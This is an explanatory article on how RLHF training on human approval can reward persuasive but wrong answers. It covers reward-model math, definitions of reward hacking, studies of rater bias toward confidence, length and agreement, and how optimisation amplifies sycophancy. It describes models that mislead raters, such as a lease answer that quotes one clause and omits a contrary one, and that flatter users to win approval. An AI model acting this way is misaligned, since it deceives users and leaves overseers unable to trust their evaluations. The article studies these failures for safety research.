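# Reward hacking of human approval on tasks that people cannot judge well

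## How models are trained on human approval

Reward hacking happens when a system learns to raise its score without doing the job its developers meant the score to measure. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the score often comes from people. Raters look at the model's outputs and choose the ones they prefer, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs. This works well when raters can tell good work from bad, but they often can't when judging a legal analysis or a summary of a long book. Training may then reward any answer that wins approval, including persuasive answers that are wrong.

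A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can then continue any document but is not yet very useful as an assistant, so developers adjust it in a second phase called post-training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, receives a score for it, and changes so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. In RLHF, the score represents a person's opinion of the output.

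### The three steps

First, a rater, who may be a paid annotator or an ordinary user, sees a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers tend to ask for comparisons because people find it hard to score answers out of ten consistently and much easier to say which of two they prefer.

Second, developers train a reward model, a separate model that predicts these choices. Asking a person about every output would cost far too much, since training needs scores by the million. The usual recipe is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into scores:

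$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers, and the left side is the probability that a rater prefers $y$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is the number that the reward model assigns to an answer. The function $\sigma$ turns the gap between two rewards into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, one point gives about 73%, and three points give about 95%. Training adjusts $r$ to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

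This formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a reward of 5 doesn't mean "good" in any absolute sense. It also doesn't include whether an answer is true. If raters choose the more confident of two otherwise equal answers 73% of the time, a well-fitted reward model scores the more confident answer one point higher, whether or not it is right.

Third, developers train the model itself against the reward model. The model at this stage goes by the name of policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$: the probability of each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the standard objective as

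$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average) over answers that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the policy before this stage. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{base}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as the new one more often produces answers that the old one rarely gave. The penalty is included because the reward model was trained on comparisons of fairly ordinary answers, so its scores for strange ones are unreliable.

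The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure: a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty weaker and lets the policy chase reward further from its starting point. (Many papers use $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty itself, in which case a larger value means *less* pressure.) The objective has an exact solution, which practical algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) try to approximate:

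$$\pi^{*}_{\beta}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the starting policy gave two answers equally often, and the first answer's reward is one point higher. At $\beta = 1$ the trained policy favours the first by about 73 to 27, the same ratio as among the raters. At $\beta = 3$ the ratio is about 95 to 5, so the model almost always chooses an answer that the raters only moderately preferred.

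Best-of-$N$ selection uses a reward model without further training. The system draws $N$ answers from the starting policy, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. A larger $N$ selects more strongly for reward. With $N = 1$ nothing changes, while with $N = 16$ the returned answer has roughly an 81% chance of being in the top tenth of the policy's answers, as ranked by the reward model.

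### Three different rewards

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities that the word "reward" can refer to. Each is a number assigned to a prompt and an answer.

- True quality, $R^{*}$, is what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer or a working program. Finding it out usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive to do at scale.
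- The human rating, $R^{\text{human}}$, is what one person with limited time says about the output. People in that position take shortcuts and miss subtle errors.
- The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is the score that the optimisation maximises, typically the output of a reward model. Since it imitates human ratings, it inherits their weaknesses, and it adds errors of its own.

For example, a user uploads a forty-page lease and asks whether she can leave early without a penalty. Clause 9 allows her to leave early, but clause 31 sets a penalty of three months' rent, so the correct answer is no.

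Suppose the reward model overvalues tidy formatting, and the policy learns to reply with thirty headings and no text under them. The training reward rises, but anyone who opens the reply sees at once that it is useless, so the human rating falls along with true quality. Now suppose the policy instead learns to answer yes, quote clause 9 word for word, explain it in clear and confident prose, and leave out clause 31. A rater with three minutes looks up the quotation, finds that it is genuine, and approves. The training reward and the human rating both rise even though the answer is wrong.

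Both cases are failures of training, but only the second misleads the developers, who check their work largely by asking people to judge the outputs. People notice the thirty headings, and the developers can then discard the model or repair the reward. But people approve of the lease answer, and their ratings may even show an improvement over the previous model. Wen and colleagues point out that exploiting the training reward alone does less harm, because people can reject outputs they recognise as bad. Their example is a summariser that produced barely readable text after other researchers trained it on ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary.

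They also argue that fooling people is harder than fooling the reward model, which is a fair reason not to assume that the second case is common. The policy gets its score only from the reward model, never from the rater who will check it later, and a trick that works only on a quirk of the reward model won't fool a person. The lease answer emerges only if the same trick works on both. We can expect this to happen sometimes, because the reward model learned its weaknesses from people. Whether it happens in an ordinary training run is an empirical question.

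### What counts as reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, a term researchers had used loosely for years. The definition compares a proxy reward, which training optimises, with the true reward. The proxy is hackable if, among the policies under consideration, switching from one to another can raise the expected proxy reward but lower the expected true reward. Otherwise, it is *unhackable*.

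This standard is very demanding. Suppose a policy can mix outputs in any proportions, and the proxy does not rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. Then the pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward cannot guide training because it scores every output the same. This result follows from the linearity of expected reward, which is an average of the rewards for each output, weighted by how often the policy produces it.

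A training reward can rank every answer correctly and still favor a worse policy. Suppose answers A, B and C have true quality 0, 1 and 3, and the training reward scores them 0, 2 and 3. A policy that gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time averages 1.8 on both measures. Switching to always giving B raises the training reward to 2 but lowers true quality to 1. The reward therefore has to get the distances between answers right as well as their order, because the distances determine which mixtures of answers score higher.

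Still, it seems odd to call this proxy a bad one. A policy that maximised it completely would always give C, the best answer. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, therefore measure the damage from a fixed starting point. They require first that the proxy be a reasonable one, meaning that it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. They then call it hackable if the policy that is best by the proxy, $\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}$, does worse in truth than the reference policy did. In the notation of *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025),

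$$J_r(\pi^{*}_{\tilde r}) < J_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $J_r(\pi)$ is the expected true reward of policy $\pi$. By this test the toy proxy is fine. The test suits RLHF, where a starting policy is always at hand, but it also lets some things through: a model that gained slightly in true quality while becoming far more convincing when wrong would pass. In everyday usage the term is broader than either definition and covers any rise in training reward that leaves true quality where it was or lowers it.

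### Misleading, deceiving and manipulating

An output misleads if it leaves the reader with a false belief, regardless of the author's state of mind. A faded road sign can mislead, and so can an honest mistake. The lease answer misleads whatever produced it, and an experimenter can show this by comparing readers' beliefs with the facts.

Deception is usually understood to require intent, meaning that the deceiver produces the false belief on purpose, as a goal or as a means to one. Researchers disagree about what intent means in a language model. One workable test is whether the model gives the misleading answer because of its effect on the reader, so that it would answer differently if the reader were sure to check clause 31. RLHF can produce misleading outputs without this kind of intent. Training may have reinforced answers that quote one supporting passage and stop, because raters approved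 of them, without the model representing anything about what raters fail to notice.

Manipulation is influence that works around a person's judgement, for instance through flattery, false urgency or an appeal to loneliness. It need not involve a false statement. Praising a user's sharp reading of her lease to win a thumbs up is manipulative even if she deserves the praise. Most people would say that manipulation also requires a purpose, but usage is less settled on this point. Some would call a system manipulative if training had shaped it to exploit people's weakness for such tactics, even if it had no plan to do so.

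The main experiment in this area, by Wen and colleagues, studies a behaviour they call "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", which is easy to misread because it means unintended by the developers. A case qualifies if the rewards, training data and prompts were all innocuous. Sophistry is "intended" if researchers tell a model to deceive its readers, or train it on flawed rewards designed to bring out flattery. Neither label describes an aim of the model, so evidence of U-Sophistry is evidence that a model misleads people, but it leaves open whether the model aims to deceive them.

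### How much frontier training still depends on human preferences

All this still matters because several laboratories continue to train models on human preferences, as their own documents from 2025 and 2026 show. For some tasks, developers can instead use rewards that a program checks, by running unit tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning with such rewards to teach models to reason.

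The clearest statement is in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, which lists RLHF among the company's training techniques, along with reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the judging. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published ten months later, describes only the aim of training, which is behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution. According to the same card, crowd workers still contribute "preference selection", but that passage repeats the 2025 wording, so it is weaker evidence than a new description would be.

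Google's documents are more consistent. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data in post-training and mentions reinforcement learning "from human and critic feedback", as well as training on problem-solving and theorem-proving. Google (2026) listed human-preference data again in the Gemini training summary it prepared under EU rules. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) refers to reinforcement learning on "human and synthetic reward signals", and SpaceXAI's later *Grok 4.5 Model Card* uses the same phrase.

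It is harder to tell whether OpenAI trains its models on human preference ratings. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, but not where the reward comes from. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and that experienced professionals created examples of knowledge work for it. OpenAI's earlier card for GPT-5.6 mentions information that users, human trainers and researchers provide. Any of this material could include preference ratings, but these descriptions don't establish whether it does.

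The Chinese technical report *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes separate rewards for verifiable and non-verifiable tasks in reinforcement learning. For verifiable tasks, rule-based checkers score logic, code and instruction-following, and model-based verifiers score science and mathematics. For non-verifiable tasks, a reward model compares each response with a fixed reference answer. The developers trained the reward model on curated pairwise preferences, using a loss similar to the Bradley-Terry loss, but the report does not specify whether people or other models supplied the preferences. They also lower the reward when the reward model reaches the right preference by faulty reasoning.

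*GLM-5* (2026) also combines fixed rules with learned reward models, because rules are precise but cover only what can be written as a rule. It adds answers written by human experts as a guide to style and quality, because optimising on model-written text alone was found to tend towards verbose and formulaic prose.

No laboratory publishes the share of its training reward that comes from people, so outsiders can't tell how large it is. It is easier to tell which tasks still rely on human judgement. Automatic checks have replaced it on tasks where a checker exists. On the rest, the reward still comes from a person's judgement, or from an AI judge or written rubric standing in for it. These are the fuzzy tasks, on which competent people may disagree about what a good answer is.

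## Tasks with no clear standard of a good answer

In 2024, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described research tasks as ranging from crisp to fuzzy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) defines both ends of this range. A crisp task, such as a mathematical proof, has clear criteria by which people can verify success, and experts reliably agree on the correct answer. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, has no such criteria, and it is harder to specify what makes an output good.

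*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that tasks with a clear standard of a good answer suit reinforcement learning, because a developer who can check answers automatically can also reward them automatically. Other tasks are harder to classify. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous players helps with checking, but an obscure player is also a correct answer and takes some work to confirm.

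Real work usually involves both clear criteria, such as whether a program passes its tests, and fuzzy ones, such as whether another engineer will find the program easy to maintain.

### Fuzzy tasks that people judge well, and badly

A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a patch of pixels a bus, but almost everyone can tell whether a photograph contains one. Bowkis and colleagues therefore add a second scale, from easy to hard to supervise. A task is hard to supervise if human judgement of the output is systematically wrong. They give the example of the luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light waves. Most nineteenth-century physicists accepted it despite the lack of evidence, though they were competent and had decades to think about it. They gave it up only after the Michelson-Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory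 of 1905.

Five tasks show how the two scales come apart:

| Task | Crisp or fuzzy | How well a rater with a few minutes can judge an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Solve a competition mathematics problem | Crisp | Well, with the answer key |
| Say whether a photograph contains a bus | Fuzzy, though people rarely disagree | Well |
| Say whether a tenant can leave a forty-page lease early without a penalty | Mostly crisp | Badly, if the answer quotes a genuine clause and omits another |
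| Write a short story | Fuzzy | Disputed |
| Say what a research paper implies for its field | Fuzzy | Badly |

Property lawyers would agree on the correct answer to the lease question, but a hurried rater gets it wrong. A lawyer with an afternoon to spend on the question could easily judge an answer to it. How hard a task is to supervise therefore depends on who is judging and how much time they have, so a developer can sometimes make supervision easier by hiring different raters.

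Sources disagree about whether people can judge short stories well. Bowkis and colleagues count writing among the fuzzy tasks that people judge well, and argue that models already write well because human feedback gave them a reliable signal. *When LLMs can write fiction, how will we know?* disagrees, at least about fiction, because what users prefer is not what we want to measure. It adds that raters may increasingly be for or against AI writing in general, which could bias their judgement of a particular story. Both may be right about different things. Most readers can tell whether a paragraph is clear, but they learn little about which of two novels is worth finishing by quickly comparing the openings.

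In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike writes that Anthropic's researchers spent a good part of 2025 working on tasks that are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, but didn't get very far. They don't know why, but their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks they have labels for don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that improve the reasoning don't help.

### Why an answer can be hard to check

People call a task "hard to verify" for several reasons, and the remedies differ.

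Sometimes nobody can state the goal. *Fundamentally Fuzzy Concepts Can't Have Crisp Definitions* tentatively suggests that concepts such as cooperation and human values may have no exact definition, and that a formula that fits one setting may fail in another. A person may also know too little to say what they want. A comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* describes someone who asks for a fusion generator but doesn't understand their own needs well enough to ask the right questions about the design. More time can help, because people often discover what they want by looking at drafts. Hiring more raters mostly shows more precisely how opinions differ.

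Sometimes the goal is clear but checking the answer takes a lot of work. Suppose a model searches three hundred company reports and returns the largest pension deficit in any of them. Anyone can confirm the figure by reading the reports, but this might take a week. By contrast, *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) notes that a user can check a web address by clicking on it. Developers can solve this problem by paying people to check the answers. A developer who can't afford to check every answer can still check a random sample thoroughly, which gives an unbiased estimate of how often the model is wrong.

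The remaining difficulty is bias, where the rater sees the answer but misjudges it in a predictable direction. More time fixes this if the cause is haste, because a rater with two hours will probably read clause 31 of the lease. It won't help much if the rater lacks the knowledge to recognise the error.

When answers take a long time to check, raters' judgements are often biased. Raters who have no time to read the lease judge by what they can see, such as clear prose and an accurate quotation, and so they reward answers that have those features. If they tossed a coin instead, their ratings would be useless but would not favour any kind of answer.

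### What more raters can fix

The usual response to unreliable ratings is to collect more of them and take the average. Suppose each rater scores an answer as

$$s_i = q + b + e_i$$

where $q$ is the answer's true quality, $b$ is a bias that all raters share, and $e_i$ is rater $i$'s own random error, with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the random errors are independent, the typical (root-mean-square) error of an average over $n$ raters is

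$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

Suppose every rater gives a confidently worded answer one point more than it deserves, and individual scores also vary randomly by about two points. A single rater is typically off by 2.2 points, and the average of a hundred raters by 1.02. Even a million raters would not bring the error below 1, because averaging cancels out the random errors but not the extra point in every score.

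Comparing two answers removes some biases. A rater who is harsh on everything marks both answers down equally, so the harshness doesn't affect which one wins. A bias affects the result only if it favors or penalizes something that one answer has more of, such as length or confidence.

A majority vote can be less accurate than a single rater. If each rater independently picks the better answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of five raters is right 68% of the time and a vote of 101 about 98%. But if the worse answer is persuasive enough that each rater picks the better one only 40% of the time, the vote of five is right 32% of the time and the vote of 101 only about 2%. The larger panel's result would also look reliable, because a second panel of the same size would nearly always reach the same wrong verdict.

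When people disagree, developers can at least see that something is wrong. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton measured how much people disagree on an especially fuzzy task. They asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 model-written research proposals, with four researchers on each group of proposals. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in that discussion.

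The researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time before discussion and 49% afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. Agreement reached 68% only on the 65 of 353 comparisons where they had revised their judgements and held them with strong confidence. When Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, agreement rose to 83%, but only 19 comparisons remained. These filters seem to have raised agreement mainly by selecting easier cases. Discussion may also have improved the confident judgements, since agreement on those was 59% beforehand, but the samples are too small to be sure.

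Agreement among raters is also weaker evidence than it looks. Ten researchers who trained in the same few places could share a preference for fashionable methods, and discussion would tend to strengthen it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that reviewers who share biases will let the same errors through. A commenter on Leike's essay argues that science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. On this view, a developer who wants to reduce bias should look for raters who differ from those already hired, even if the new raters are individually no better.

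### What a fuzzy answer can fall short of

The formula above includes a true quality $q$, and Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing a proxy with a true reward. But nobody can write $q$ down for a fuzzy task, so it is fair to ask what standard the model has failed to meet. One possible reply is that approval is the only standard, so a model that wins approval has succeeded by definition.

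*LLM verification* (2025) distinguishes properties whose ground truth is human judgement from properties whose ground truth is in the world. Whether a joke is funny to the people in a room depends only on their reaction, but a rater's opinion has no bearing on whether a tenant owes three months' rent. Most useful outputs involve both kinds of property. A travel plan, for example, should appeal to the traveller and list only trains that exist.

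Researchers usually use an expert's verdict as a stand-in for true quality. This works well if the expert can see what the rater misses, and Bowkis and colleagues recommend experiments in which non-experts judge such tasks and an expert supplies the correct answer. It works less well where experts disagree, as Baig and colleagues found, or make the same mistake, as physicists did about the aether. A model that perfectly predicted the researchers' preferences would have learned their taste in proposals, which may not be good. The difficulty is greatest in conceptual work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith contrasts it with tasks that have a numerical measure of success, and with ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating. People test conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which he considers a comparatively weak test.

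Another possible standard is the verdict the rater would reach with all the relevant information and time to consider it. This works well for the lease example, where the user approved of the answer but would withdraw her approval if she read clause 31. The answer was therefore bad by her own standard. This approach also allows for differences in taste, since two fully informed readers can prefer different stories.

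But no one can observe this verdict. Researchers can only approximate it, and someone has to decide which facts are relevant and how to present them. A persuasive selection of facts could produce the same error that the information was meant to remove. People may also lack the skill to use the information they are given. For example, a layperson can have a complete proof and still be unable to follow it.

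A third option is to wait and judge an answer by its results. Evaluators can check a forecast against what happened, or reassess a strategy memo a year later. Bowkis and colleagues credit much of the progress of science to this kind of correction, which works best where hypotheses are easy to test. However, the results often arrive too late for training. They also depend on luck as well as the quality of the advice, since a sound investment can lose money, and they rarely show how the alternative would have turned out.

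Some tasks may also lack safe feedback from outcomes, as Charlie Griffin notes in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. For example, giving a powerful AI system the opportunity to cause serious harm could reveal whether it does so, but the test might itself cause that harm. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practising instead on research problems whose results came out after a model's training data ends. These problems have known answers, but they only cover questions that someone has already settled.

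Each stand-in for true quality covers some fuzzy tasks and misses others. Experimenters can often detect a fault in the ratings, though, without settling what true quality is. They can keep the substance of an answer the same, change something that raters themselves would not accept as a reason for preferring it, and see whether the ratings change. If they do, a model can gain approval without giving answers that are better by any reasonable standard. This method finds only the biases that someone thinks to look for, and it needs a feature that people agree is irrelevant. Confident wording is a good candidate, but length is harder to use because a longer answer may contain more information.

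### What raters reward when they can't judge the substance

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, came close to running this experiment on confident tone. They had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions, some to sound authoritative and persuasive and others to sound cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of 1,500 outputs, another marked errors in them, and a third rated how assertive they were. A change of tone might also change how many real errors a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

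The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general and missed more in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while Hosking and colleagues found fewer, apparently because cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels, on which this result depends, are not strictly unbiased. They also found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores, which is weaker evidence of bias because good answers may deserve to sound confident.

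A separate experiment in the same paper, on 900 outputs, suggests that factual accuracy counts for little in an overall score. Hosking and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much each type of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also found more factual errors in answers that belonged to a different question, even though they were told to judge the facts regardless of the request. Their poor opinion of these answers seems to have led them to find more factual errors.

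The most detailed early evidence on length comes from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They started from language models with seven billion parameters and trained reward models and policies on each of three preference datasets: human ratings of long answers to questions (WebGPT), upvotes on the technical forum Stack Exchange, and conversations with model-generated preferences (RLCD).

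| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and the learned reward | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Share of the reward gain in training not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

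Human raters on WebGPT preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, but the scores of the reward model trained on their choices closely tracked length. Almost all of the policy's gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to the reward models learning little from most of the comparisons and relying heavily on a few easy ones where length predicted the raters' choice. Most of the length problem on WebGPT therefore came from how the reward model learned from the raters' choices.

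In the last two rows of the table, a reward that ignored content did about as well as one learned from preferences. This result needs some caution because AI judges, not people, decided the wins, and those judges may favour long answers. Length alone can't explain the result either. When Singhal and colleagues picked the longest of eight answers from the starting WebGPT model, those answers won only 48% of the time, although they were longer than the answers from the policy trained on length.

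Formatting is hard to separate from length because longer answers tend to have more headings and bullet points. Neither Hosking and colleagues nor Singhal and colleagues varied formatting on its own, so some of the apparent preference for length could be a preference for tidy structure.

Agreement with the user raises a different issue, because people often have good reason to like it. Agreement is sycophantic when it endorses what the user believes or wants and accuracy or sound judgement would not. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for sycophancy in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 label each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from these labels. The model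 was right on 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as good as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful answers, so a less accurate answer could still gain from agreeing with the user if the inaccuracy reduced its chances only slightly.

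Sharma and colleagues tested cases where truthfulness conflicts with agreeing with the user. They collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two replies to a user who held one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user, and the researchers made it as convincing as they could by using a reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. Five people judged each pair without access to the internet. They usually preferred the truthful reply, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

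The crowdworkers in this experiment did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the agreeable reply did not flatter them. They chose it when they could not tell a good argument from a bad one. This suggests that some of the apparent taste for flattery in preference data is ordinary difficulty in judging claims. Taking a majority vote among more raters would help with the easier misconceptions, where most people choose correctly, but is less likely to help with the harder ones, where fewer do.

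More recent evidence that people prefer agreement is more precise and somewhat weaker. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examines HH-RLHF, along with Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the difference varied in size between datasets, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Counting all agreement as sycophancy will therefore overstate the problem. The paper also cites Cheng and colleagues (2026), who found slightly more sycophancy in preferred than in rejected answers across four datasets.

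The 2026 analysis concludes that human preferences favour agreement with the user in some cases, depending on the subject, how open the user is to correction, whether the claim is valid and how the ratings were collected. Averaged over a whole dataset, this bias is slight, and it would matter little if training passed it on at the same strength.

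## How training enlarges the raters' biases

Training can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens. They start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which reweights the starting model's answers by $e^{\beta r}$. They then ask how this reweighting changes the share of answers with some property, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong.

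### How a 60–40 preference becomes a habit

Suppose a user states a false belief. The starting model agrees with it in 20% of its answers and corrects it in the other 80%. Raters who compare an agreeing answer with a correcting one prefer the agreeing one 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model that fits these choices gives agreeing answers a higher reward, and the gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.405$$

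If we assume for simplicity that all agreeing answers earn one reward and all correcting answers earn another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$.

| Optimisation pressure $\beta$ | Odds of agreement | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.375 | 27% |
| 5 | 1.90 | 65.5% |
| 10 | 14.4 | 93.5% |

The raters' preference is 60–40 in every row. The model's behaviour becomes more one-sided because the objective favours higher reward and does not require the model to match the raters' split.

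The general result covers any property of an answer. Let $g(y)$ be 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. For a given prompt, the change in its share is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

A behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting model's own answers. For a yes-or-no property such as agreement, training multiplies the odds by $m_1/m_0$, where $m_1$ is the average weight of agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the average weight of correcting ones. Agreement grows if $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$.

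The size of the change also depends on how often the starting model agreed. In the example, agreement rose from 20% to 65.5%. If the starting model had agreed in only 0.1% of its answers, the same reward gap at $\beta = 5$ would have raised agreement to about 0.75%. Training therefore has little agreement to amplify when the model reliably knows the answer. Agreement grows more on questions where the model is unsure, which probably include many that raters also find hard.

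When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1 + \beta r$, so agreement grows if agreeing answers earn a higher *average* reward. The change is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the gap in average reward, where $p$ is the starting share of agreeing answers. In the example, this approximation gives a rise of 6.5 percentage points at $\beta = 1$, and the exact rise is 7.3.

### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

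The reward gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Shapira and colleagues measure the raters' bias on a prompt by averaging the log-odds of their choices over such pairs:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1, y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is an agreeing answer and $y_0$ is a correcting one, both drawn from the starting model. If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward model learns them perfectly, $B(x)$ equals the gap in average reward.

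The bias is towards the user's side, whichever side that is. Raters could favour agreement with a user who thinks a new tax will help the economy and also with one who thinks the tax will hurt it. A reward model trained on a dataset that balances the two positions would still learn to reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief.

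A few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins, so counting how often agreement wins isn't enough. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, as before, but the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1% of the time. Raters still prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs, but its average reward is now about 0.09 lower than that of correction, so very weak training would reduce agreement. Once $\beta$ passes about 0.1, though, training increases agreement, because it mostly drops the fawning answers and keeps the rest. At $\beta = 1$ the model agrees 25% of the time.

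Rare extreme rewards can also make training reduce agreement even when agreement has the higher average reward, as a counterexample by Shapira and colleagues shows. Suppose every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, and corrections earn 0 except for an outstanding 1% that earn 10. Under weak pressure ($\beta = 0.1$), agreement rises from 20% to 21%, but under strong pressure ($\beta = 1$), it falls to 0.3% because of the outstanding corrections. The gap in average reward is therefore a reliable guide only under weak pressure, while the result under strong pressure depends on which kind of answer appears among the very highest scores.

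Real preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters lean towards agreement but the best-fitting reward model tends to score correction higher. They also prove that small prediction errors can't cause this reversal. For instance, if every win probability in mixed pairs lies between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.405 still produces a reward gap in the same direction as long as the reward model's predictions are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

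### Best-of-N selection

Best-of-$N$ selection uses only the order of the rewards. In the simplified example every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so the system returns a correction only if all $N$ answers are corrections. The probability of agreement is

$$1 - 0.8^N$$

which is 59% for $N = 4$ and 97% for $N = 16$. These figures would be the same if raters preferred agreement 51 to 49, or 99 to 1. Doubling every reward would also make no difference to best-of-$N$, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$.

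Rewards usually vary within each group, so many corrections score higher than many agreeing answers. If the rewards in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same gap of 0.405 gives only about 33% agreement at $N = 16$. The general rule, which resembles the one for reinforcement learning, is that a behaviour becomes more common when it covaries positively with $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the given one.

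### Measurements on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement. They took questions with known answers from public benchmarks and turned them into prompts from a mistaken user, who either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or doubted the model's previous answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 64 agreeing answers by telling the model to support the user, and 64 correcting answers by telling it to put accuracy first. They scored the answers with three open reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

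On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, answers that agreed with the user received a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Corrective answers received the higher reward on most prompts, so optimising the reward should make a model less sycophantic.

The researchers next split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average reward, and ran best-of-$N$ with answers from a different model. A larger $N$ produced more agreement on prompts where the reward favoured it and less where the reward favoured correction. That model also became more sycophantic after PPO training.

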